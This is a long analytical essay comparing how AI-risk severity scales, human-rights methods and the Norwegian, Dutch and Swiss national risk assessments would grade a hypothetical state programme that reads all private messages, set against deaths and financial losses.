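| 5% | 0.9 billion | 1 billion | 91% |

At an annual discount rate of 3% or more, a 50-year loss of political freedom is close to a permanent one in severity. At 0.1%, the permanent loss is about 20 times worse, which would put it at least one level higher on a scale where each level represents ten times as much harm.

The usual reasons for discounting money don't transfer easily to freedom. A dollar is worth more today than later partly because a government can invest it, which it can't do with a year of free speech. It is also hard to see why silencing someone should matter less just because it happens in 2100. Uncertainty is a better reason to discount future losses of freedom, since the regime may fall or the country may no longer exist. The economist Nicholas Stern used a rate of 0.1% in a 2006 review of climate change to allow for the chance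 that humanity would not survive. An analyst who has already multiplied each year's loss by the regime's chance of surviving that long should not discount again for the same possibility.

Without discounting, even a small chance of permanence can outweigh the rest of the expected loss. Suppose the 50-year loss has a 1% chance of becoming permanent. Over a 1,000-year horizon, this adds 475 million expected person-years, about a fifth of the original 2.5 billion. Over a million years, it adds about 500 billion, or 200 times the original. The philosopher Huemer (2020) made a similar calculation about the survival of the species. With 8 billion people alive at a time, 80-year lives and a million years to come, there would be 100 trillion future lives, so a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives.

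Arithmetic like this is a reason to take small risks of extinction or world dictatorship seriously. It is much less helpful for comparing a surveillance programme with an epidemic, because the answer depends almost entirely on the time horizon, and nobody can justify a precise one. An analyst can avoid this problem by counting losses over a stated period, such as 50 years, and separately reporting any chance that the losses are permanent, with the evidence for it.

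## Severity scales written in words

Descriptive scales let an assessor grade a harm without converting it into person-years. Each column of the scale covers one kind of harm and has its own anchors, which are descriptions of outcomes that define each severity level. The assessor compares a case with the anchors in every column and grades the whole case at the highest level that applies.

Rating a disaster by its highest level in any column, instead of its average, prevents one that is severe in only one column from getting a low rating. A disaster that killed two million people and did no other kind of harm would average only 1.4 out of 5 on a scale with ten columns. Using the highest level also avoids counting one loss several times in overlapping columns, such as privacy, civil rights and democracy.

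### Five levels of harm

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a scale of this kind to compare 24 AI risks. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland led the study. Five of the scale's ten columns matter most for political harm.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Human and civil rights | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
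| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor inconvenience at most | Slight irregularities at most | Contained breach of basic data at most |
| 2 Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant or severe restrictions on thousands of people | Election interference and widespread misinformation | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Major or widespread violations affecting thousands | Systematic voter suppression, weakened institutions | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
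| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systematic violations or near-total suppression, affecting up to millions | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting over 1 million people, or widespread surveillance of a society |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Complete abolition of rights, or a global catastrophe for them | Global collapse of democracy, or "authoritarian lock-in" | "Total surveillance state", or global loss of privacy |

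The other columns cover infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic or malicious content, and differential treatment. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level if a risk could cause several types of harm.

Unlike the definitions in OpenAI's framework or California's law, this scale allows a harm to be catastrophic even when nobody has died and no money has been lost. But its political columns are harder to apply than a count of deaths, because an assessor has to decide whether thousands of people have suffered "severe restrictions" (level 2) or "major" violations of their rights (level 3).

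### From sorting harms to grading them

The columns come from CSET's framework, which sorted harms into kinds and left severity for later. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, developed it partly by classifying about 100 incidents over a year. They separated tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as violations of privacy or democratic norms. Their annotators identified deaths most consistently and disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had happened. In one incident, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball. Some people might say this disappointed viewers, while others might say it distressed the fans or the referee.

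Simon Mylius, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, added the levels. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025), he used a language model to grade news reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Spot checks suggested that the model's severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20% of incidents. Two points on the five-point scale separate voter suppression from authoritarian lock-in. The differences were more common in columns that depend on wording than in those that depend on numbers.

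Mylius also stated that the levels were not meant to be equivalent across columns, only to show how severe a harm was compared with others of the same kind. This matters a great deal when an assessor takes the highest level from any column, because doing so equates a level 4 data breach with a level 4 massacre.

The current version of the incident scale, MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, has 13 columns, including new ones for psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation. It keeps a separate rating for each column, which is sensible because under the highest-level rule an extra column can raise a case's grade but never lower it. The scale rates single incidents, so MIT warns that it misses harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. This limit matters for surveillance because a programme that reads messages for ten years is continuous, with no single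 event that starts or ends it. An incident database might record only the day a newspaper exposed it.

### What the experts estimated

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 80 rated power centralisation and 106 rated loss of privacy.

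For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among the five severity levels, according to how likely they thought each level of harm was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and companies would add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", governments and companies would make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

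| | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation: chance of level 5 | 18% | 11% |
| Power centralisation: average severity | 3.47 | 2.9 to 3.1 |
| Loss of privacy: chance of level 5 | Above 5% | 5% to 10% |
| Loss of privacy: average severity | 3.44 or less | About 3.1 or less |

The ranges follow from the study's overall results. With mitigations, every risk still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and only five stayed above 10%. Loss of privacy was not among those five, or among the five with the highest average severity under business as usual. Mitigations lowered the average severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points.

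Power centralisation also worried experts who had not rated it. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to name their three greatest concerns, 23.5% named it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

These estimates come from people who study AI risks, who may be more worried than other experts. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that specialists have tended to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The 95% interval around the 18% average, from 12% to 25%, shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how accurate their judgement is.

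### What an 18% chance of catastrophe can mean

An expert could rate power centralisation at level 5 because they expect a permanent dictatorship or because they expect a $100 billion financial loss. Suppose one panel gives the financial loss a 16% chance and the dictatorship 2%, and another panel reverses those figures. Both would report an 18% chance of catastrophe, although the second panel thinks dictatorship is eight times as likely as the first panel does.

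The study encourages the financial reading by defining power centralisation as AI-driven concentration of power and resources that leads to unequal benefits and greater inequality. Two experts commented on markets rather than on a government that its citizens could no longer remove. One supported a rating by citing the growing share of the American stock market held by the ten largest companies. The other predicted that big firms would squeeze out AI start-ups and estimated the resulting losses at between $100 million and $10 billion, which is level 4.

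Even experts who rated the same risk could use different columns. State surveillance falls under a separate risk, which also includes disinformation and propaganda. One expert rated that risk by its effect on democratic norms, while another pointed to deaths from disinformation in the war between Russia and Ukraine. The message-reading case therefore overlaps with three of the 24 risks, but none of the three probabilities is specific to it.

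The 18% is still useful as a ceiling. Every authoritarian lock-in counts as level 5, so experts who applied the scale consistently cannot, on average, have given more than 18% to a lock-in caused by power centralisation, and they may have given it far less. A lock-in is also hard to observe within five years, because an expert looking at 2030 would have to judge whether a new regime was very unlikely ever to end.

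"Total surveillance state" has a similar problem, because experts may disagree about whether one already exists. An expert who thought China qualified, and that AI was responsible, could reasonably say a level 5 harm had occurred before the survey began. Another who took "total" literally might expect no country to reach that level by 2030.

This mixture also weakens the claim in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* that most established frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The paper supports this claim with American guidelines on dam safety, where the feared catastrophe is a flood that kills people. A 10% chance of losing $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's annual output, might be tolerable even though a 10% chance of a million deaths surely would not be.

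Changing the definition of a catastrophe can greatly change its estimated probability. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments that required about 800 million deaths for a catastrophe and produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The tournaments also drew on different people, so the definition may not explain the whole difference between the results.

Averaging severity levels hides further differences in harm. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the average multiplies each level's number by its probability and adds the results, which treats the steps between levels as equal. An even chance of level 3 or level 5 therefore scores 4, the same as a certainty of level 4. In the physical column, the first could mean an even chance of 50 or 2 million deaths, an expected toll of about a million, while the second could mean a certain toll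 of 200. The study's five most severe risks have averages between 3.44 and 3.49, and differences that small are almost no evidence of which risk is worse.

### Whether the columns match

Saeri and colleagues doubt that people who accept the scale would be about equally troubled by any two outcomes at the same level, as they would be if the columns matched. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million, and say that agreeing on a better scale would take its own Delphi study.

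The mismatch is clearest in the privacy column. If hackers steal the names and addresses of 1.1 million customers from a shoe shop, the breach reaches level 4, which in other columns means mass casualties or an authoritarian takeover. Most people would be annoyed by such a breach but would not consider it as serious as those events.

The privacy column also ranks breaches poorly, because its levels up to 4 depend mainly on how many people are affected. One expert in the study mentioned a 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross that exposed data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people, including missing people and people separated from their families by conflict. That breach reaches only level 3, one level below the shoe shop example.

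Political harms can rank surprisingly low. Election interference is at level 2, alongside nonfatal injuries and losses of up to $1 million. If a foreign government tipped a national election, the harm would therefore rank below a factory fire that killed one person, unless the assessor found a higher level for it in another column.

Even the ratio of money to deaths changes between levels. Level 3 begins at one death or $1 million, and level 4 at 100 deaths or $100 million, so both thresholds imply $1 million per death. Level 5 begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death.

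The researchers first set the financial threshold for level 5 at $10 billion, which implied $10,000 per death. They raised it after six experts tested the survey, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. A higher threshold helps the scale distinguish between risks, but how often a loss occurs has little to do with how severe it is, and authoritarian takeovers, for example, would be no less severe if they became common. The change also left a gap between levels 4 and 5, where a loss of $50 billion now falls.

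Several experts described $20 billion a year as catastrophic, so they seem to have counted losses over the whole five years. Counted that way, a persistent harm can reach a threshold that none of its individual incidents would meet. The political columns have no way to add up harm over time. Five years of voter suppression get the same level as one rigged election season, unless the assessor decides that democratic institutions have broken down.

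### The message-reading case in ten columns

Scoring the message-reading case takes some judgement in three of the columns.

| Column | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 1 | Nobody dies or is hurt |
| Infrastructure damage | 1 | Services keep running |
| Property damage | 1 | The programme destroys nothing |
| Financial loss | 4 | $500 million a year, or $2.5 billion over five years |
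| Environmental damage | 1 | None specified |
| Toxic or malicious content | 1 | Officials read messages but publish nothing |
| Differential treatment | 1 or 3 | Officials obstruct opponents, which counts only if political opinion is a protected characteristic |
| Human and civil rights | 4 | Systematic violations affect all 50 million residents, but some rights survive |
| Democratic norms | 3 or 4 | Elections continue, but the opposition cannot organise |
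| Privacy | 4 or 5 | The state reads every private message, but does not watch everything people do |

The message-reading case's highest level is 5 if the country counts as a total surveillance state and 4 if it doesn't. A million deaths is level 5 and the pathogen that kills 10,000 people is level 4, so the message-reading case ties with one or the other. Bostrom's grid ranked the pathogen above the message-reading case. The $100 billion cyberattack, which fell just short of OpenAI's threshold, reaches level 5 on this scale.

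The result depends uncomfortably on the word "total". Two assessors could agree on every fact about the programme and still score it differently. One who pointed out that people could still talk privately at home would give it a 4, and one who thought that hardly mattered would give it a 5.

The top grade also comes from the least informative measure of the harm. The case can reach level 5 only in the privacy column, and it does so on the first day, before anyone has abandoned a protest or a political party. The columns that describe what the opposition has lost stop at level 3 or 4. If the government read everybody's messages for a month and then destroyed the system, the grade would be the same as for fifty years of surveillance.

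A case could also reach level 5 through the democracy column, but only through a global collapse or a lock-in, and nothing in the message-reading case shows that its rulers are permanent. The scale therefore puts a loss of political freedom that lasts fifty years in one country and then ends at level 4, with every other authoritarian takeover, including one that voters reverse after three years.

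### Scale, scope and irremediability

Human-rights assessments account more directly for harms that nobody can repair. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, ask companies to judge the severity of an impact by its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and whether it is irremediable. An impact is irremediable if nobody can restore the victims to their former position, which is the weakest of the meanings of "irreversible".

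A company might find that it underpays its cleaners, has leaked some customers' addresses and has sold a government the software behind the message-reading programme. The company can repay the cleaners, and the leak does most customers little harm. The software affects 50 million people, takes away several of their rights and does harm that money cannot repair. It ranks first on all three tests, so the company can treat it as the most severe without converting the harm into a number of deaths.

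The method is less decisive when the tests give different results. The pathogen is worse than the message-reading programme in scale, because it kills, and death cannot be remedied, but the programme is worse in scope because it affects far more people. The Guiding Principles give no formula for weighing one test against another. They also treat severity as relative to the other impacts a company has identified, so they rank that company's impacts by priority rather than assigning a fixed level that two companies could compare.

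Severity scales written in words give likelihood a smaller role than ordinary risk management does. According to Saeri and colleagues, ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk, advises organisations to rank risks by their impact weighted by likelihood. The UN human rights office advises that severity should matter most, and that a company should not neglect a very severe impact merely because it is improbable. This protects against underestimates of how often a customer will abuse a product. Taken too far, it would lead a company to spend everything on improbable dangers and nothing on frequent, moderate ones.

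The Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation separate from the European Union, has adapted these tests to AI. Its HUDERIA methodology, adopted in 2024, covers democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights. An assessor studies the context in which an organisation will use a system, consults people the system may affect, and then judges the scale, scope, reversibility and probability of possible harms. The methodology ends with a plan to reduce these harms, which the organisation should revisit as the system or its surroundings change.

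Because HUDERIA covers harm to democracy, an assessor of the message-reading case could report the loss of an organised opposition as a harm to the whole country, as well as 50 million separate intrusions. But the methodology is voluntary, and a government that reads its citizens' messages would probably describe the programme as a matter of national security. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, which HUDERIA supports, doesn't require countries to apply its rules to activities that protect their national security interests.

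The EU AI Act also needs a severity scale, because it names fundamental rights but doesn't grade the damage to them. *Assessing the (Severity of) Impacts on Fundamental Rights* (2025), by the legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Cristiana Santos, addresses this problem by treating impacts on a right as more or less severe, even before a court has found a violation. This matters for surveillance because many interferences with privacy are lawful. A warrant to read one suspect's messages and an order to read everyone's both interfere with the same right, and an assessor needs a way to say how much worse the second is.

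### Refusing to trade rights against other gains

Many supporters of the human-rights method would object to putting its results on a common scale with deaths and money, mainly because a right belongs to a particular person, and a benefit to somebody else doesn't compensate that person for losing it. The Guiding Principles apply this to companies. Charity or other good works that a business does in support of human rights do not offset a failure to respect them in its own operations.

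The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps that individuals hold against decisions that would benefit the majority. If a government could override a right whenever the total benefit was large enough, the right would give the least protection to the people who most need it. For example, the freedom of a small opposition party's members will nearly always look minor beside a promised gain in safety for 50 million people.

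If lives and freedom are measured on the same scale, a government whose surveillance ended the killing of 200 protesters a year could subtract the lives saved from the freedom lost and argue that the programme did little net harm. Someone who refuses to trade off rights would reject the subtraction and ask whether the government could have prevented the killings by restraining its police.

Under human-rights law, governments may limit privacy, expression and assembly for purposes such as public safety, provided that the limit is lawful, necessary and proportionate. Judging proportionality means weighing what a measure achieves against the harm it does to the people it affects. Reading one suspect's messages to prevent a bombing could pass this test, but permanently reading everyone's messages would be very hard to justify.

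The practical objection to refusing to rank violations is that resources are limited. A regulator with ten investigators cannot pursue every violation at once, and if it won't rank them, it will still choose some over others, perhaps because they were easier to prove or attracted more publicity. Under the Guiding Principles, a company that cannot address every impact at once should start with the most severe ones and those that delay would make irremediable.

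But setting priorities is different from trading one right against another. A company that deals with the message-reading software first still has to pay its cleaners properly. A severity scale used only to decide what comes first is therefore compatible with the refusal to trade rights. A capability threshold is harder to reconcile with that refusal, because a harm below the threshold may get no safeguards under that framework. A developer could partly meet this objection by keeping separate protections for lesser violations.

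### Civil liberties beside public health

The White House published the Cyber Incident Severity Schema in 2016, and US federal agencies use it to decide how urgently to respond to a cyber incident. The schema lists civil liberties alongside public health. Its six levels, from 0 to 5, use the same wording for different kinds of harm instead of defining each level separately for each kind.

| Level | What the incident threatens |
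|---|---|
| 0 Baseline | Nothing of consequence |
| 1 Low | Unlikely to affect public health or safety, national security, economic security, foreign relations, civil liberties or public confidence |
| 2 Medium | May affect any of these |
| 3 High | Likely to have a demonstrable effect on any of these |
| 4 Severe | Likely to have a significant effect on health or safety, national or economic security, foreign relations or civil liberties |
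| 5 Emergency | Imminent threat to large-scale critical infrastructure, the stability of the national government or American lives |

This design avoids equating breaches of privacy with numbers of deaths. An official only has to judge whether the effect on civil liberties is "demonstrable" or "significant", but two officials may use those words very differently. A level 3 incident counts as serious enough to justify a coordinated federal response. The schema also combines severity with likelihood, since levels 1 to 3 differ largely in how probable an effect is.

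If a foreign state broke into American phone networks and read everyone's messages, the effect on civil liberties could raise the incident to level 4. That effect could not raise it to level 5, an emergency, because the description of level 5 covers only failing infrastructure, an unstable government and deaths. Reading the messages would cause none of these.

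## National risk assessments that score democracy beside deaths

Unlike the American cyber schema, some national risk assessments allow the loss of democracy to receive the same top grade as mass death. Governments use these assessments to compare threats such as floods, epidemics and attacks, so that ministries can decide what to prepare for. Experts write a scenario for each threat and grade its damage on a fixed list of criteria. Norway and the Netherlands have criteria for both deaths and damage to democracy. Switzerland has no criterion for democracy itself, but it assigns a value in francs to disrupted public order and lost confidence in government.

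### Norway's four ratings

The Norwegian Directorate for Civil Protection (DSB) wants to protect five things: life and health, nature and culture, the economy, societal stability, and "democratic values and capacity to govern". DSB's *Risk Analysis at a Societal Level* (2019) defines two types of consequence for each, and assessors grade every type from A (very small) to E (very large).

To grade a loss of democracy, assessors rate four characteristics from 0 (not present) to 3 (present to a great extent):

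1. a threat to the work of parliament and the government
2. a threat to the work of key institutions, meaning the central administration, courts, financial sector and media
3. a violation of key values such as equality, freedom of expression and democracy
4. a violation of the individual's security and integrity

The average of the four ratings determines the grade, and an average below 1 gets no grade at all.

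| Grade | Average democracy rating | Deaths | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 to 1.3 | 1 to 5 | 1 |
| B | 1.4 to 1.7 | 6 to 20 | 2 |
| C | 1.8 to 2.1 | 21 to 100 | 4 |
| D | 2.2 to 2.5 | 101 to 300 | 8 |
| E | 2.6 to 3.0 | More than 300 | 16 |

A reasonable assessor might give the message-reading case a score of 2 for parliament and government, because parliament still meets but no opposition can organise to win seats. Institutions might also get 2, because the courts and ministries function but journalists can no longer protect their sources. Values and individual integrity would both get 3, because officials read everybody's private messages. The average is 2.5, which is grade D, the same grade as 101 to 300 deaths. One more point on either of the first two characteristics would raise the case to E.

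The pathogen that kills 10,000 people gets an E, one grade higher. The gap is smaller than it sounds, because 301 deaths would also get an E. The bands for deaths suit a country of about 5.6 million people. If they were scaled to the 50 million people in the message-reading case, grade D would cover roughly 900 to 2,700 deaths.

The democracy ratings need no such adjustment because they don't count people. Like MIT's privacy column, they also ignore how long the harm lasts.

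### How a top grade can total "small"

DSB also gives each scenario an overall size. It converts the grades to points, as in the table, and adds up the points for all the types of consequence. A total of 1 to 10 is "very small", 11 to 20 "small", 21 to 40 "moderate", 41 to 70 "large" and 71 to 160 "very large".

A scenario that completely destroyed Norwegian democracy but did no other damage would score 16 points, and its total consequences would be "small". The same is true of a disaster that killed 10,000 people and did no other damage. But a disaster that kills thousands of people nearly always does other damage too, while a loss of political freedom is much more likely to happen without it. An epidemic on that scale would put more than 1,200 people in hospital, which is another E, and could easily cost businesses more than 10 billion kroner, which is a third. Its total would then be at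 least 48 points, or "large".

In the message-reading case, the other damage is mainly economic. DSB's type for indirect financial losses includes permanent costs from changed security requirements, which covers what firms have to pay for separate secure systems. At a rounded rate of ten kroner to the dollar, the programme costs 5 billion kroner a year. One year of losses gets a D, so the case totals 16 points and is "small". Ten years of losses get an E, which raises the total to 24 points, or "moderate", with 16 from lost business and only 8 from lost democracy.

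Read literally, the type for social and psychological reactions adds nothing to the assessment of the message-reading programme. It covers reactions among people whom an event does not directly affect, and the programme directly affects everyone in the country. The type otherwise looks more promising, because assessors rate seven characteristics of an event, including whether the victims could escape it and how easily other people could imagine being in their place.

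Adding up grades therefore has the opposite fault to MIT's highest-level rule, because a sum favours events that cause many kinds of damage over an event that causes one kind of severe damage. Norway's scoring puts democracy at a particular disadvantage because one of its two types of consequence, loss of territorial control, was not in use in 2019. Democracy could receive at most 16 of the 144 points available, compared with 32 for life and health and 32 for the economy.

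DSB warns that its charts have weaknesses and are a starting point for discussion rather than a ready-made list of priorities. It reports the separate grades as well as the total, but a minister who looked only at the total would still miss much of what the separate grades show.

### Whether surveillance damages the "capacity to govern"

The D for the message-reading case depends on a generous reading of the four characteristics. DSB defines a threat to elected bodies as an event that could reduce the ability of parliament and the government to do their jobs. A government that knows its opponents' plans can do its job more easily, so an assessor who took the definition literally could rate the first two characteristics 0, which would lower the average to 1.5.

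The other two characteristics have a different weakness. They apply when an event "is perceived as an attack" on key values or on the individual. If that means the public must perceive it as one, a secret programme scores 0 for both.

| How the assessor reads the case | Four ratings | Average | Grade | Deaths with the same grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing the opposition damages institutions, and the public knows | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2.5 | D | 101 to 300 |
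| Institutions still do their jobs, and the public knows | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 1.5 | B | 6 to 20 |
| Losing the opposition damages institutions, but the programme is secret | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1.0 | A | 1 to 5 |
| Institutions still do their jobs, and the programme is secret | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | None | None |

The four assessors agree about what the government is doing, but their grades range from zero to the equivalent of 300 deaths. They differ because the score combines damage to democratic values with damage to the state's capacity to govern. This works well for terrorism, since an attack on parliament damages both, but surveillance can damage democratic values while improving the state's capacity to govern.

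### Six Dutch indicators, later five

The Dutch method gives more guidance on what counts as damage to democracy. The 2012 handbook, *Working with scenarios, risk assessment and capabilities* (Van der Horst, Pruyt and colleagues), lists six indicators:

1. political representation
2. the government and its public servants
3. public order and security
4. independent courts
5. constitutional rights and freedoms, including speech, association and voting
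6. core values such as tolerance, solidarity and trust between citizens

Damage must be structural rather than confined to a single incident. Assessors count the indicators an event damages and judge whether the damage is limited, average or substantial.

| Extent of the damage | One indicator | Two indicators | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A | B | C |
| Average | B | C | D |
| Substantial | C | D | E |

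They then lower the grade one step if the damage lasts only a few days and raise it one step if it lasts six months or longer. For immediate deaths, A means fewer than 10, B up to 100, C up to 1,000, D up to 10,000 and E more than 10,000. The Dutch threshold for the top grade is therefore more than 30 times Norway's, although the Dutch population is only about three times as large.

The message-reading case damages political representation and substantially damages constitutional rights, which makes it a D. It rises to E because the programme lasts longer than half a year. The pathogen's 10,000 deaths are just inside D. On these two criteria, the 2012 handbook ranks the message-reading case above the pathogen, the reverse of the Norwegian result.

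The ranking no longer holds under the current guidelines, ANV's *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022). ANV is a network of Dutch research institutes and government agencies that carries out the national assessment. Its guidelines drop core values from the democracy criterion, leaving five indicators, and group the columns differently.

| Extent of the damage | One or two indicators | Three or four | Five |
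|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A | B | C |
| Average | Not used | C | D |
| Considerable | C | D | E |

Damage that lasts more than half a year now raises the grade only if the damage is limited on every relevant indicator. The message-reading case still damages two indicators, one of them considerably, so it gets no increase for duration and is graded C, two grades lower than in 2012. To reach E, a programme would have to damage four indicators considerably, or all five with at least three considerably.

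The Dutch government's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026) confirmed in June that the national security strategy for 2023 to 2029, and the risk analysis behind it, remain the government-wide framework. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, lists violation of the democratic constitutional system as one of 18 impact criteria, alongside fatalities, costs and long-term damage to nature.

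### Vlek's doubts about the Dutch method

The psychologist Charles Vlek evaluated the Dutch assessment in a 2013 article in *Risk Analysis*. His concerns included the choice of scenarios, the reliability of the experts' judgements and the way the method combines very different impacts. All three are more serious when assessing harm to democracy than when assessing floods.

Engineers can calculate how much land a broken dyke would flood, but there is no such calculation for whether damage to free speech is average or substantial. The 2012 handbook offers only an estimate of the proportion of officials or citizens involved. It does, sensibly, ask experts to record a lower and an upper limit alongside their best estimate. In the message-reading case, a cautious expert might see average damage to rights and no other damage, which gives a C after the increase for duration. With E as the upper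 limit, the range runs from C, the grade for 100 to 1,000 deaths, to E, the grade for more than 10,000.

Combining the indicators by counting them treats them all as equally important. Freedom of religion, speech and association and the right to vote make up a single indicator. Under the 2022 guidelines, abolishing all of these rights while parliament, the ministries, the police and the courts kept working normally would get a C, the same grade as abolishing only free speech. In practice, a parliament could hardly work normally without voters, so assessors would probably find damage to other indicators too. Still, the grade measures how many institutions an event has damaged better than it measures how much freedom people have lost.

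ANV acknowledges part of this difficulty in the guidelines. It says the criteria for social and political stability indicate what an event might lead to in society, whereas those for deaths and costs measure units. A C for democracy therefore means a different kind of thing from a C for deaths, even though both appear on the same chart.

### Swiss prices for disorder and distrust

The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026) describes how Switzerland's 2025 assessment converts every kind of damage into francs. The assessment has 12 damage indicators, each with eight classes, and a price for each unit of damage. It values a death at CHF 7.4 million, based on research into what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying.

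Disrupted public order and security, indicator S2, is valued at CHF 500 per person-day (one person affected for one day). At that rate, one death counts the same as 14,800 person-days of disruption, or about 40 years for one person.

It is unclear whether the message-reading case counts under S2, which covers people who experience "restrictions on order and security". These include disruptions from internal unrest, and from security measures that affect or excessively restrict daily life. Reading everyone's messages is a security measure, but people in this case still go to work, shop and travel as before, and the streets are quieter than they were.

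| Whom the assessor counts under S2 | Person-days a year | Price a year | Deaths with the same price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because daily life goes on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The 500,000 people whom surveillance deters (illustrative) | 182.5 million | CHF 91 billion | About 12,300 |
| All 50 million residents | 18.25 billion | CHF 9.1 trillion | About 1.2 million |

The programme's damage ranges from none, if the indicator covers nobody, to as much as the pathogen's within three days, if it covers every resident. No other method produces such a wide range, because this one assigns a value to a day of surveillance and multiplies it by the whole population and by every day of the year.

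Assessors can also choose a class instead of a number. The method values the highest class, which starts above 100 million person-days, at 170 million person-days, or CHF 85 billion. Using classes avoids an absurdly large figure, but the 500,000 deterred people and the 50 million residents both fall into the highest class, so they would get the same value, equal to that of about 11,500 deaths.

Loss of public confidence in government, S6, has no natural unit, so FOCP describes eight classes in words and assigns each an average price.

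| Class | Loss of confidence | Signs of it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few days, on issues of medium significance | Highly critical news reports | CHF 27 million |
| 4 | A few to several weeks, on significant issues | Large demonstrations | CHF 870 million |
| 6 | Several weeks, considerable and general | Mass demonstrations across the country, long strikes | CHF 8.7 billion |
| 8 | Lasting, severe or even irreversible | Groups that organise public life themselves, even vigilantes | CHF 87 billion |

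Switzerland's highest price for a political loss equals that of about 11,800 deaths, so such a loss can rank with a very large disaster. But the signs used to assess the loss are all public acts. An effective surveillance state would prevent the demonstrations and strikes and frighten journalists out of critical reporting. Its citizens might have lost all confidence in the government and hidden it, as Kuran's account of preference falsification would predict, and an assessor looking for these signs would find none.

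The indicator could even rate protests that restore political freedom as more severe than the repression that provoked them. Suppose a newspaper exposes the message-reading programme, and several weeks of mass demonstrations and strikes force the government to shut it down. The protests would fall into class 6, which counts as much as nearly 1,200 deaths, while the programme might have scored zero for years.

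Only the economic damage is certain to count in the Swiss assessment. At a rounded rate of 0.8 francs to the dollar, the programme's $500 million a year is CHF 400 million, which is equivalent to about 54 deaths on the assessment's scale. A quiet, effective surveillance state could therefore be scored mainly as a burden on business.

The gap begins with the indicators, which FOCP selected partly from the Swiss constitution, citing the articles that each one protects. The cited articles include those on life, public order, the environment and cultural heritage, but not Articles 13 (privacy, including mail and telecommunications), 16 (free expression), 22 (assembly) or 34 (political rights). Surveillance takes away what those four articles protect. The omission is understandable, because civil protection agencies mostly deal with floods and power cuts.

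### When the state is the source of the harm

One objection to borrowing any of these methods is that they treat the state as what needs protecting. They measure how badly an event has hurt the government's ability to function or the public's trust in it, and a repressive government may do well on both. The Norwegian and Swiss scores for the message-reading case largely support this objection.

The Dutch guidelines are an important exception. Under ANV's rules, damage to rights is considerable if parliament's decisions or the constitution confirm the loss, or if extremist groups, criminal organisations or "parts of government" make rights impossible to exercise in a substantial area. A government therefore could not escape a high rating by legalising its surveillance programme. The guidelines also count undermining, meaning damage whose effects may appear only later, which fits a programme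 that gradually weakens an opposition.

A separate criterion for violations of human rights treaties can apply to the Dutch state itself if its institutions no longer intervene and nobody can challenge the violation in court. Denying civil and political rights starts at B and rises one grade if it happens on a large scale and another if it involves violence. Without violence, the message-reading case can't get more than a C, two grades below the highest, however many people it affects. An isolated war crime also gets a C.

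So a national assessment can count harm by the state if its definitions include that harm and one of its scenarios describes it. ANV's *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022* (2022) contains more than 60 scenarios under nine themes. The themes include "foreign subversion of the democratic constitutional system" and polarisation, extremism and terrorism, but none is about subversion by the Dutch government. DSB analyses events that would require extraordinary government action to manage, and its 16 risk areas include politically motivated violence and cyberattacks but not abuse of power. A government would be unlikely to plan such action against its own message-reading programme if it believed the programme was keeping order.

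An assessment can also omit surveillance that a government introduces in response to another event. The 2012 Dutch handbook tells assessors to score the direct and automatic consequences of an event, but not the side effects of decisions about how to respond. For example, after an accident at a chemical plant, the harm done by an evacuation does not count unless the evacuation is part of the scenario. Suppose terrorists kill 50 people and the government responds by reading all private messages. Assessors following this rule would count the 50 deaths but not the lost freedom. The rule makes sense for comparing accidents, because it keeps a clumsy response from raising an accident's score. But governments often expand surveillance after an attack, so the rule could exclude the largest political harm of terrorism.

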